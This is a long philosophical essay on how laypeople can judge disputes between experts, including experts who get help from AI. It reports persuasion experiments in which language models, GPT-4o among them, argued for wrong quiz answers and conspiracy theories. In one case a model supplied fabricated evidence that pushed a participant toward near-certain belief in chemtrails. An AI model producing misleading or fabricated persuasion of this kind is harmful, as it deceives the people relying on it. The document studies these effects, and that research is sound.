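Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) reject the idea that AI systems can be experts. *Experts or Authorities?* responds to scholars who hold that a sufficiently accurate system has expertise and authority over people, who would then be obliged to rely on its predictions. The paper uses virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual abilities of the knower. It argues that expertise requires a relation to understanding that AI systems do not have and abilities that they do not show. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the University of Zurich's biomedical ethics institute (IBME), the claim covers large language models, which can have only a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

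DuVall agrees that language models do not understand what they write, so the disagreement is about whether experts must understand their subject. Grundmann thinks they typically do but need not. His example is Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who supposedly could see correct solutions without having proofs. I doubt the example settles much, because Ramanujan clearly had extraordinary mathematical ability even without proofs, and Ferrario and colleagues find that AI systems lack ability as well as understanding.

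Rico Hauswald is more open to treating AI systems as epistemic authorities, sources whose judgement a layperson has reason to accept over her own. His article "Artificial Epistemic Authorities" assesses the arguments for and against doing so. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, reports that Hauswald would revise the standard view of authority to make room for language models, and objects that a system that cannot take responsibility or be held accountable cannot be an authority. Hauswald (2026) replied in *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*. "Bullshit" here is a philosophical term for talk produced without concern for its truth, and his title raises the possibility that such talk could still be reliable.

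A juror doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the case against the cue doesn't depend on it. Suppose Hauswald's side is right and some system is a reliable authority on crash physics. If the juror could ask it whether the SUV hit the man, its answer would be good evidence. But a witness who tells the same system to argue that the SUV hit him has chosen the conclusion himself, and the system's knowledge only improves the argument. Goldman's first step would then succeed, since the source of the rebuttals has more knowledge than the opponent. His second step, from superior knowledge to probable truth, would fail, because nobody asked the system whether the SUV hit the man.

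Ferrario and colleagues allow that a person who successfully makes an AI system their own can form a "hybrid" agent with it, and that this hybrid can be an expert. If they are right, a witness who uses AI to check his calculations may deserve more trust than he would alone. But a juror who hears only his rebuttals can't tell him apart from a witness who repeats sentences he doesn't understand.

### When the help favours one side

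In the worked example, the likelihood ratio was exactly 1 when the juror knew that A had help and the help was equally good for either conclusion. Real AI help may suit one side better, and speakers who are right may be more or less likely to use it than speakers who are wrong, either of which would change the ratio.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that AI debaters persuade better when the position they defend matches their own beliefs. If those beliefs are mostly true, AI helps the side that is right more than the side that is wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a speaker with AI help wins 95 per cent of the time when right and 85 per cent when wrong. The ratio of these rates is about 1.12, so a juror who started at even odds should be 53 per cent confident that a winning speaker is right. Winning would still be evidence, but much weaker than in the example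 without AI, where the figure was 70 per cent. On a question where the model has learned a popular mistake, its help would favour the wrong side.

An AI system's training may also affect which side it helps more. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), non-expert judges who heard a lone advocate for one answer were less accurate when the advocate was a skilled human than when it was a weak AI system, as the argument against the cue would lead us to expect. With an advocate on each side, however, more skill made the judges more accurate. The paper suggests that the AI systems were weak at defending false answers partly because their developers had trained them to be helpful and honest. If such training keeps working as models improve, AI would help true cases more than false ones. But a speaker defending a false case can look for a system without that training, or describe the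 task as debate practice.

Who uses AI matters even more. In the worked example, a win counted slightly against A when A had AI help 80 per cent of the time if wrong and 20 per cent if right. If we swap those two figures, A wins 90 per cent of exchanges when right and 43 per cent when wrong, a ratio of about 2.1. A win should then make the juror 68 per cent confident in A, which makes winning nearly as good evidence as it was without AI. Speakers with weak evidence need help more, which supports the original figures. Well-funded researchers may have better systems and more practice with them, which supports the swapped ones. A juror doesn't know how often either group uses AI, and the rates could differ between medicine and crash reconstruction, or change within a year.

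The argument also concerns only one cue, performance. A witness cannot produce a research record or twenty years of past predictions during an exchange, and how AI affects those is a separate question. The argument does not affect direct argumentative justification, where the hearer can check the premises and reasoning herself. The prosecutor's point that the test dummy was much smaller than John O'Keefe would have been just as good if a chatbot had thought of it, because the jurors could compare the measurements.

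## The view that laypeople should stop judging the contest

If a layperson learns little from watching an AI-assisted expert win an argument, she could stop judging the contest. Two writers have recommended something close to this, though neither was writing about AI-assisted experts. The philosopher Neil Levy thinks laypeople can't use any of Goldman's five cues as Goldman hoped. The blogger Scott Alexander thinks people whom a good debater could talk into anything should mostly ignore arguments they can't check.

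### Levy's case against the five cues

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, agrees that Goldman's cues distinguish better experts from worse ones, and that people already use them. But Goldman also wanted the cues to answer Hardwig's conclusion that laypeople's trust is blind, by giving a layperson grounds for saying that she trusts well and her neighbour trusts badly. Levy argues that applying the cues carefully enough to do this requires the expertise that laypeople lack.

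Levy argues that performance in argument can expose a speaker who hardly knows the subject, but that in a long public dispute both sides send people who know the material. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. He was thinking of industry-funded speakers on climate change, but his point also applies to a witness who prepares with a chatbot.

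Levy takes a more favorable view of agreement among experts, which is real evidence and which a layperson can find out about from the press or citation counts. Dissenters know this, so they often admit that the consensus exists and blame it on groupthink, political pressure or journals that shut critics out. To assess that charge, a layperson would have to know how much scientists in the field ought to rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy. A biologist accepts evolutionary theory partly on trust and is right to doubt a hypothesis that conflicts with it. Levy thinks the proper amount varies even within a discipline, so only insiders can tell when there is too much.

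Someone who doesn't know which expert to trust probably won't know which meta-expert's appraisal to trust either. Credentials don't settle the choice, because both sides have them in lasting disputes. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, lent his name to the campaigns of doubt that Levy discusses. Opponents of COVID-19 vaccines could cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of mRNA technology.

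Each side also accuses the other of having something to gain. Climate sceptics take industry money, and they reply that climate scientists depend on grants and want prestige. Levy thinks a layperson who is genuinely in doubt can't weigh these pressures, though Levy doesn't consider them equal. Defenders of the consensus often say that a scientist who overturned it would become famous. Levy answers that collecting strong evidence against it, if there were any, would take many years and the help of other laboratories, and the same pressures would make that help hard to get.

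Track records look more promising, but even a mechanic's is hard to judge. A driver can tell that her new brake pads work, but not whether the old ones needed replacing. Track records on larger questions are even harder to judge. Researchers have linked the 2008 recession to at least 10,000 extra suicides in Europe and North America, and to more than 250,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, yet others find that overall mortality tends to fall in recessions. Experts haven't resolved this, although deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count. A layperson can hardly do better at settling a disagreement between economists and epidemiologists about the effects of lockdowns.

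Levy adds that when a track record is clear, people have usually already used it to settle the dispute. This would explain how a cue can be reliable in general but useless to the person who needs it. Suppose, with invented figures, that in 80 of every 100 disputes only the expert who is right has serious credentials, and in the other 20 both experts do. A layperson who follows credentials, and tosses a coin when they are equal, will be right in about 90 disputes out of 100. But the 80 easy disputes soon end, and in the 20 she keeps hearing about, she is right about half the time.

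This argument is strongest for long public controversies. When a patient gets two conflicting diagnoses, the dispute is new, and nobody has yet filtered out the cases that are easy to judge. Disputes at trial are also new, but lawyers do some of the filtering in advance because neither side wants to call a witness without credentials.

### Judging experts as a kind of trespassing

Levy supports his view with a comparison to the thinkers described in Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018), who are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they are not. Ballantyne's best-known example is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes, who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested such doses and didn't find the effects he had promised.

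Trespassing can also be less obvious. Whether people have free will is a question for philosophers, neuroscientists and psychologists. A philosopher who realises this, and knows no neuroscience, has learned that she formed her opinion without some of the relevant evidence and skills. Ballantyne thinks this gives her a reason to be less confident unless she has a good defence, even though it is not evidence for or against free will.

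Ballantyne considers three defences. The trespasser might know that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, that her own evidence is conclusive, or that her skills carry over. He thinks trespassers can seldom rely on any of them. Skills in particular transfer poorly between settings, and he cites a study of Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street but couldn't solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school. He also expects many trespassers not to notice their mistakes, since people who know little about a field tend not to realise how little.

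Levy asks what hope the rest of us have if Pauling was unreliable about medicine. Levy reserves the word "trespasser" for people who are experts in something else, so a layperson isn't strictly one. (*Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, by Ballantyne and Dunning, applies it to untrained novices as well.) But Levy argues that a layperson who decides between two experts has the same defect as a trespasser. When she realises how she reached her verdict, she has what philosophers call a defeater, a reason that undermines her justification for holding it.

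One can object that Pauling judged a vitamin, whereas a juror judges people like Pauling, which may not require any chemistry. Viewers of the German debate about diesel fumes could discover, without knowing any toxicology, that Dieter Köhler had done no research on nitrogen oxides. Levy would ask how they know that this lack of research matters, given that Köhler was a lung specialist. Another philosopher had classed William Happer, a physicist who denies that human activity is causing climate change, as a trespasser, but Levy points out that climate science needs physicists. To tell whether someone is outside his field, we have to know where the field ends. Noah Smith's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* raises the related question of who gets to define the boundaries of expertise.

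I think the comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Levy draws. Under Ballantyne's principle, trespassers should lower their confidence, and a layperson who leans only slightly towards one expert may already have lowered hers enough. Goldman claimed only that she could have some reason to lean. Levy grants in a footnote that judging between two answers arguably takes less expertise than finding one. But a slight lean is worth having only if it is right more often than not, and she may have no reason to think it is when one side has designed its case to mislead people like her.

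### Trusting well

According to Levy, we use the cues to extend trust we already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities will trust a stranger with a degree from one of them, and people who trust other institutions do the same with theirs. In his example, few Fox News viewers or *New York Times* readers check the record of an expert who appears there. They go by a caption giving the expert's position and assume that the outlet chose sensibly. Levy thinks both groups are responding rationally. On his account, climate sceptics usually go wrong because they started from unreliable sources, and telling them to check credentials more carefully wouldn't help.

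Levy's advice to laypeople is therefore to trust well, which he admits may not be very useful. He would rather change their environment. When societies grew larger and buyers no longer knew sellers by reputation, governments passed laws, and merchants set up trade associations and stock exchanges, so that strangers could rely on the quality of goods and on one another's credit. Levy wants similar arrangements for knowledge, so that the more reliable news outlets reach more people, real experts are more visible than charlatans, and widely trusted institutions endorse well-tested claims. He warns that these arrangements could give governments and companies power they would be tempted to abuse.

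Institutions can disagree too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended vaccinating children aged 12 to 15, but the UK's vaccination committee, the JCVI, recommended against it because of considerable uncertainty about safety. The UK government authorised the vaccine for this age group a few days later anyway.

Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, separates the two disagreements. The UK government and the JCVI were answering different questions, because the government had considered disruption to schooling and children's mental health, which weren't the committee's concern. The JCVI and the CDC did answer the same question, and they contradicted each other. Watson thinks laypeople should suspend judgement in such a case until expert opinion settles, and shouldn't ask a vocal group of non-experts to break the tie. But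 a parent who trusted both bodies still had to accept or refuse the injection. She could follow her own country's advice, but where she lives isn't evidence about whether the vaccine is safe.

Levy's advice is no better for someone who starts by trusting the wrong people. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, defines an echo chamber as a social structure whose members have actively excluded and discredited outside voices. If we tell these members to rely on the sources they trust, they will stay in the echo chamber. Levy accepts this, which is partly why he works on institutions instead of advising individuals. But whoever decides which news outlets reach more people must first judge which are reliable. Citizens who can't choose between experts will find it just as hard to tell whether that person judged well.

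### Fields that outsiders cannot check

Whether we can have independent grounds for trusting an institution may depend on the subject. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* calls a field obvious if an average adult can see whether its work succeeds. I can't follow a paper in aeronautical engineering, but planes rarely crash. That gives me reason to trust the profession, and therefore the licences it issues and the papers that pass its peer review.

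In a subtle field, outsiders can't tell good work from bad. Particle physics is probably one, but nuclear engineers depend on its results, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no such link a cognitive island, where people need expertise to recognise expertise. He thinks morality and aesthetics are the most likely examples. Other fields come close for a time, and he suggests calling these cognitive swamps. Following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, he gives the example of high finance before the mortgage crash.

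Some philosophers have concluded that expert advice is useless on an island, because only beginners need it and they can't recognise who can give it. Nguyen disagrees, because most people who want moral advice already know something about morality. If a friend keeps producing arguments that improve my views, I have reason to think she understands the subject better than I do.

But I would be using my own moral judgement to recognise the improvement. If my judgement is roughly sound, I will choose advisers who make it better, but if it is badly wrong, I will choose advisers who share my errors and make me more confident in those errors. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. He thinks it can trap careful people, because nothing outside their own judgement corrects it.

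Levy's account seems right when a dispute is isolated from anything outsiders can check, since a layperson can then only extend whatever trust she has. Elsewhere she can do better. Levy could repeat that disputes outsiders can check don't last, which is probably true of single questions. But an airline passenger who trusts engineers because their planes fly can also extend that trust to an open question, such as whether a new alloy is safe. How far she can extend it depends on how similar the questions are, and research on transferring skills gives a reason for caution.

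Crash reconstruction shows the limit of trusting a science when its experts disagree. A juror has excellent reasons to trust mechanics, such as the bridges she drives over, but both witnesses rely on it. Whether either of them can work out what happened on one snowy night is a separate question, and usually nobody learns the truth afterwards, so their accounts can't be checked against it.

Nguyen also doubts that islands can have a "public license", meaning an uncontroversial way to evaluate experts. People with different moral views will pick different moral experts, and will rank even the same experts differently. Levy's proposal needs something like a public license, since an institution's endorsement of an expert won't help people who dispute its authority to give one. So Levy's reforms look most practical in fields like engineering and much of medicine, where outsiders can see some of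 the results, and least practical for disputes about morality and perhaps economic policy.

### Learning not to be persuaded

Alexander's advice concerns the arguments themselves. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in 2013, he describes reading *Ages in Chaos*, Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history. The book convinced him. The rebuttals then convinced him that he had been a fool to believe it, the replies to the rebuttals convinced him too, and this went on for several more rounds.

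Alexander stopped being swayed by Velikovsky's arguments when he read other cranks. Some wrote almost as well as Velikovsky, and each seemed to have proved a theory that ruled out the rest. The theories explained the story of Noah's flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or the waves from a meteor strike, so at least three of the four had to be false. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and since he didn't want to spend thirty years studying it, he decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

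Alexander named this attitude after learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up after repeated failure. If false arguments in some field convince him as often as true ones, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his earlier opinion. Manufactured superiority has the same ratio because of the speaker, but here the cause is that the listener would have believed either conclusion. The problem therefore remains even if every speaker is honest and nobody uses AI.

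He also says he will refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such an argument is right, which goes further than his reasoning allows, because a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The ratio may not be exactly 1. Suppose true theories about ancient history would convince him 90 per cent of the time and false ones 80 per cent. If he gave Velikovsky one chance in a hundred beforehand, being convinced by the book should raise that to about 1.1 per cent, so he would lose almost nothing by not reading it. If he had started at 50 per cent, it should move him to about 53 per cent.

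One objection is that someone who ignores arguments will ignore good ones. Alexander can reply that people who can't tell good arguments from bad ones wouldn't gain by listening, since they would accept the bad ones just as readily. He still trusts his own reason, except when judging notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. But he thinks the average uneducated person should be far more suspicious, and that for 99 per cent of people, 99 per cent of the time, it is a mistake to act on an idea just because the argument for it seems good. He gives no data for those figures.

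But a person who ignores arguments keeps the opinions she already has, so the result depends on where she got them. Alexander writes that people protect themselves by rejecting whatever sounds weird, and that in some circles it sounds weird to say astrology doesn't work. He grants that people who never learn this helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or homeopaths, but says they are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and spread the idea until ordinary people will consider it.

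His example of how to avoid this is medicine. Doctors are often criticised for ignoring exciting new studies, although by the estimates he mentions between 50 and 90 per cent of medical studies are wrong. Doctors wait for specialised organisations to sift the studies and tell them what to conclude. Some people in medicine must therefore remain open to argument so that the rest don't have to be. A patient who trusts this arrangement is trusting an institution, much as Levy recommends, and she has little protection if the people running it are no longer open to argument.

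AI could extend Alexander's exception to many more subjects. He found arguments about ancient history unreliable because people like Velikovsky had worked hard to build persuasive cases for false theories. Language models could produce such cases in subjects that never attracted a Velikovsky. If they do, readers should be just as cautious about those subjects, but they will then also dismiss a chatbot's corrections of their own false beliefs.

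### Two specialists and a patient

Suppose two specialists disagree about whether a patient with chronic pain should have surgery, and both use a chatbot to answer her questions. Levy's view implies that she should find out which treatment is recommended by the medical bodies she already trusts, and whether either specialist profits from the advice, rather than count who answered more objections. This works if her trust is well placed and those bodies agree. If they disagree, her trust in them doesn't help her choose between the specialists.

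On Alexander's view, neither specialist's replies should change her mind. If one recommends the standard treatment and the other an unusual one, she should stay with the standard treatment, however good the argument for the other sounds. If both treatments are standard, she should stay undecided about which works better. She can repeat his experience with the cranks by asking a chatbot for the best case for surgery and then the best case against it. If both convince her, she has learned not to rely on feeling convinced. If only one does, she has learned less, since the chatbot may have argued that side better.

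Ballantyne suggests that trespassers get a "right of way" by testing their ideas on someone who knows the other field. The patient could do something similar by showing both recommendations to her family doctor. She would then have to judge her doctor's expertise correctly, and Ballantyne acknowledges that this approach raises the old problem of how non-experts recognise expertise.

A layperson can also base her decision partly on matters she understands better than any specialist. Watson imagines an operation that would probably reduce a patient's pain but would keep her from visiting her grandchildren for six months. Even if the surgeon is right about the pain, the patient may reasonably refuse.

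Jurors may not look up what professional bodies say, so Levy's advice is of little use to them. Alexander's advice would leave a juror undecided between two reconstructionists, and in a criminal trial she would then have to acquit unless the other evidence was enough to convict. A judge could help by appointing an expert who works for neither side, which fits Levy's preference for better institutions. But the judge would have to choose that expert, and most judges are laypeople in crash physics too.

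## Whether the more persuasive speaker is the more accurate one

Goldman's defence of argument as a cue and the case against it lead to opposite, testable predictions about whether more persuasive speakers tend to be more accurate. If they do, a layperson has some reason to follow whoever convinces her; otherwise, Alexander is right that she should give little weight to being convinced. Most of the recent tests use AI speakers, because a researcher can assign an AI system either side of a question and then check what it wrote.

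A speaker can be accurate in the sense that their individual claims are mostly true, or in the sense that the conclusion they defend is true. A witness who picks only the facts that suit his client can be accurate in the first sense but not the second. Experiments on political persuasion can measure only the first, since policy questions have no agreed answers. A few experiments use questions where the right answer is known, or nearly so, and these come closer to the layperson's problem of deciding which expert is right.

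### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with five groups of human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, each participant rated a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader arguing for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political, and the researchers measured persuasion as the difference from that group. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or a machine.

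The weakest group of humans were ordinary online workers. A second group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 such workers who competed in a tournament to change people's minds. The researchers also hired 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The strongest group was 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and earned more the closer they came to matching the AI. They could also win prizes of up to £1,000.

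| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on listeners (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 16 hours of research, 25 practice conversations | 9.7 | 4.1 |

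The AI systems beat the elite debaters by 4.6 points, and the data are compatible with a true lead of 3.1 to 6.1 points. Even the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, below the AI systems' average of 13.9. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more.

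Coaching 43 of the debaters raised their persuasive effect by only one point, which could be chance. In two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations with a note of how far each had moved the listener, and looked up what the AI would have written at any stage. An expert witness might likewise rehearse with a chatbot for a month before a trial. Such practice seems to add little for people who already argue very well, but a crash reconstructionist who has never debated may have more to gain.

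### What the listeners responded to

The AI systems wrote replies of 294 words on average in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. To test whether this explained the gap, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. These systems did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, give or take 1.7).

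The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Listeners rated the restricted AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much. The researchers conclude that AI persuades better mainly because it can fit in more claims.

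Across 13 sets of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. If listeners had given credit only for true claims, we would expect the number of true claims to predict persuasion better than the total. But 13 data points are too few to conclude much from the gap between 0.89 and 0.75, especially as speakers who make more claims generally make more true ones too.

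Listeners' reports about individual conversations are stronger evidence. Their sense that the other party had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of that party's claims that were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Their feeling of having learned a lot was associated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

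Participants could have looked up most of these claims in an afternoon, so many were exoteric by Goldman's definition. But the claims came at more than two a minute, too fast to check, so they might as well have been esoteric. A layperson who keeps score of which points were answered will also tend to favour a speaker who can make three times as many points. A courtroom gives some protection, because witnesses talk at human speed and lawyers decide what they are asked. That protection is limited, since even the restricted AI did as well as world-level debaters. A witness who could deliver its replies as his own would be far more persuasive than most.

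The AI's lead over the human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Its lead was therefore somewhat larger among the people who most need to rely on experts.

### Methods that raise persuasion and lower accuracy

An earlier set of experiments tested how making an AI system more persuasive affects its accuracy. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They varied the models, instructions and training, and used an AI system with web access to check 466,769 claims. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

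Overall, 81 per cent of the claims were accurate. Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. It moved listeners by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did less well. But the models became less accurate when told to supply facts. In one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under that instruction, compared with 78 per cent under the others. For the larger GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another.

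Training had a similar effect. The researchers built a reward model to predict how much a reply would change a listener's mind, and used it to choose from at least 12 replies that the language model drafted at each turn. For models whose code and weights are public, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The largest difference came from training the researchers didn't do. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI doesn't disclose what it changed, so we can't tell whether the same change caused both differences.

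In one exception to this pattern, the researchers trained models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round, and accuracy rose by 4.9 points while persuasion didn't change.

Inaccurate claims could help a model persuade people, or they could simply be a by-product of producing many claims quickly. The evidence favours the second explanation. One model was no more persuasive when told to use made-up information than when told to use facts. That instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test is fairly weak evidence. But across all the experiments, the number of inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims.

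If a listener had to choose between two of these AI systems and picked the more convincing one, she would often be picking the less accurate one, though she would also hear more true claims from it. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods produced 22.5 claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16 per cent of them inaccurate. That is about 16 true claims and 7 false ones, compared with about 5 true and 1 false.

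The trade-off may not hold for every comparison. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate. All the models had the same instruction to provide information, so accuracy seems to depend heavily on the developer. A layperson reading an AI-written rebuttal usually doesn't know which model wrote it.

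### Arguing for the wrong answer

None of these experiments shows whether a persuasive speaker is more likely to be right, since they concern proposals that reasonable people dispute. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a quiz instead in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In the main experiment, 888 people each answered ten two-choice questions. A fifth of them worked alone. The rest could chat with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers secretly assigned the persuader to argue for either the correct or the incorrect answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

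Claude was more persuasive than humans whether it argued for the correct or the incorrect answer, and its advantage was larger when the answer was incorrect. Quiz takers chose the correct answer 88.6 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 85.1 per cent when a human did. They chose the incorrect answer 45.7 per cent of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4 per cent when a human did.

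Claude's larger gain over human persuaders when arguing for incorrect answers doesn't show that it had a special talent for deception. Humans arguing for correct answers already succeeded 85 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Claude closed about a quarter of the gap between the human success rate and 100 per cent when it argued for correct answers (3.5 points out of 14.9) and about a sixth when it argued for incorrect ones (10.3 out of 64.6).

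Both Claude and the human persuaders still did much better when they had the correct answer. They were assigned correct and incorrect answers equally often, so quiz takers who agreed with Claude were right about 66 per cent of the time, and those who agreed with a human about 71 per cent. Much of this accuracy must reflect what the quiz takers already knew. Someone who knew 70 per cent of the answers and ignored the chat would agree with 70 per cent of the persuaders who had the correct answer and 30 per cent of the others, so she would be right in 70 per cent of the cases where she agreed. A more persuasive speaker lowers that figure by winning over people who would otherwise have relied on their own knowledge, and a juror who knows no crash physics has little knowledge to rely on.

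The researchers also suggest that Claude had an advantage because it wrote with more conviction than the humans did. The 2026 experiments don't support this explanation. The AI systems in those experiments used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, and controlling for such words didn't reduce the AI systems' lead. Both results may be correct, since confidence could matter more in a short exchange about a trivia question than in a 15-minute exchange about housing or immigration.

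Claude's influence also declined over repeated interactions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues connect this decline with people learning that the AI was unreliable. Someone who hears an expert witness only once has no chance to learn whether that witness is reliable.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The most encouraging evidence about AI persuasion comes from a 2024 experiment on conspiracy theories. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had a chatbot, now known as DebunkBot, try to talk them out of it. Their belief in the theories fell and stayed lower. People who hold such beliefs have a reputation for ignoring evidence, so the result suggested that a patient speaker with good evidence can weaken a false belief.

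In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans across four experiments each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about 91 per cent of the theories false, so the side arguing for the theory was usually wrong.

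The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed the safeguards. Average belief in the theory started at about 55 out of 100. It fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory, replicating the earlier finding, and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The difference between the fall and the rise could easily be due to chance. The safeguards made little difference. The ordinary version of GPT-4o lowered belief by 12.9 points and raised it by 11.9, and it tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

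One participant thought there was a 49 per cent chance that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, the participant began to talk about standing up to people in power and raised the estimate to 99 per cent. A second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims, lowered the estimate to 10 per cent.

The signs a layperson might use to judge accuracy slightly favoured the less accurate side. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than those against them (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5) and as containing more information that was new to them. They thought the two kinds of chatbot were about equally unbiased. Yet in the experiment with ordinary GPT-4o, 23 per cent of the checkable claims made for the theories were clearly false, compared with 4.5 per cent of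 those made against them.

The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of the people who heard the chatbot argue against a theory, which was usually the accurate side, shifted their views by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard it argue for one. The researchers hadn't predicted this difference and noticed it only after looking at the data, so it needs to be replicated. When participants wrote mock social media posts, hearing the case against a theory improved the posts a great deal, and hearing the case for one did little harm.

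Simply telling GPT-4o to persuade people using only accurate and truthful arguments made a bigger difference. The case against the theories remained about as effective as before, at 11 points, while the case for them now moved people by only 4.6 points, and just 6 per cent of its claims were clearly false. The model still made people more confident in mostly false beliefs, even though it used mostly true statements.

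So the same model could favour the truth or not, depending on its instructions. The persuader writes those instructions, and the listener never sees them. Developers could remove that choice by training their models to refuse to argue for falsehoods, and Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracy theories. If every available system did the same, a fluent AI-written case for a conclusion would itself be evidence for it.

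Having the model refuse to argue the false side could work for chemtrails, where it can tell which side is false. It wouldn't help with the death of John O'Keefe, because a model that doesn't know whether the SUV hit him can't tell which side to refuse. Most disputes between real experts are more like the O'Keefe case.

### The people whom the chatbot did not persuade

Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, argue that randomised trials give too narrow a picture of conversations with persuasive chatbots. They accept that trials can show cause and effect, but object that they usually measure a belief just before and just after one session and treat the chatbot as the same stimulus for everyone. DebunkBot wrote 1.4 million words from a single paragraph of instructions, and every conversation was different.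 They think researchers should test several versions of the instructions and find out what people believe about AI before the conversation begins.

The critics also read the transcripts of DebunkBot's conversations, especially those with people who hadn't changed their minds. Some dismissed the chatbot as gullible. One told it, "I can't argue with a computer." Others argued that liberals had programmed all chatbots. Resistance mattered most among the participants most invested in their theory. The critics suggest that a failed attempt to change someone's mind may even strengthen the belief, although they don't measure this and acknowledge that the evidence for such effects is disputed.

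The critique doesn't cast much doubt on the average effect, which a second team has reproduced in part and which now holds for several models. It is useful here because it shows how some people reacted. The resisters hardly discussed the evidence. They asked whether the speaker was naive and whose interests it served, the questions that Goldman and Guerrero would have a layperson ask. Here those questions led them to reject a speaker that was usually right. Asking about interests helps only if the layperson has some way to get the answer right.

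### Telling listeners that the speaker is an AI

There is little evidence that people discount arguments they know to be AI-written, so labels may not protect them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. Liu and colleagues mention an experiment in Hebrew in which AI persuaded people as well as humans did, although the participants knew what they were talking to. In Liu and colleagues' own experiment, quiz takers knew that the persuader might be an AI and might not be helpful, but still accepted nearly half of Claude's wrong answers.

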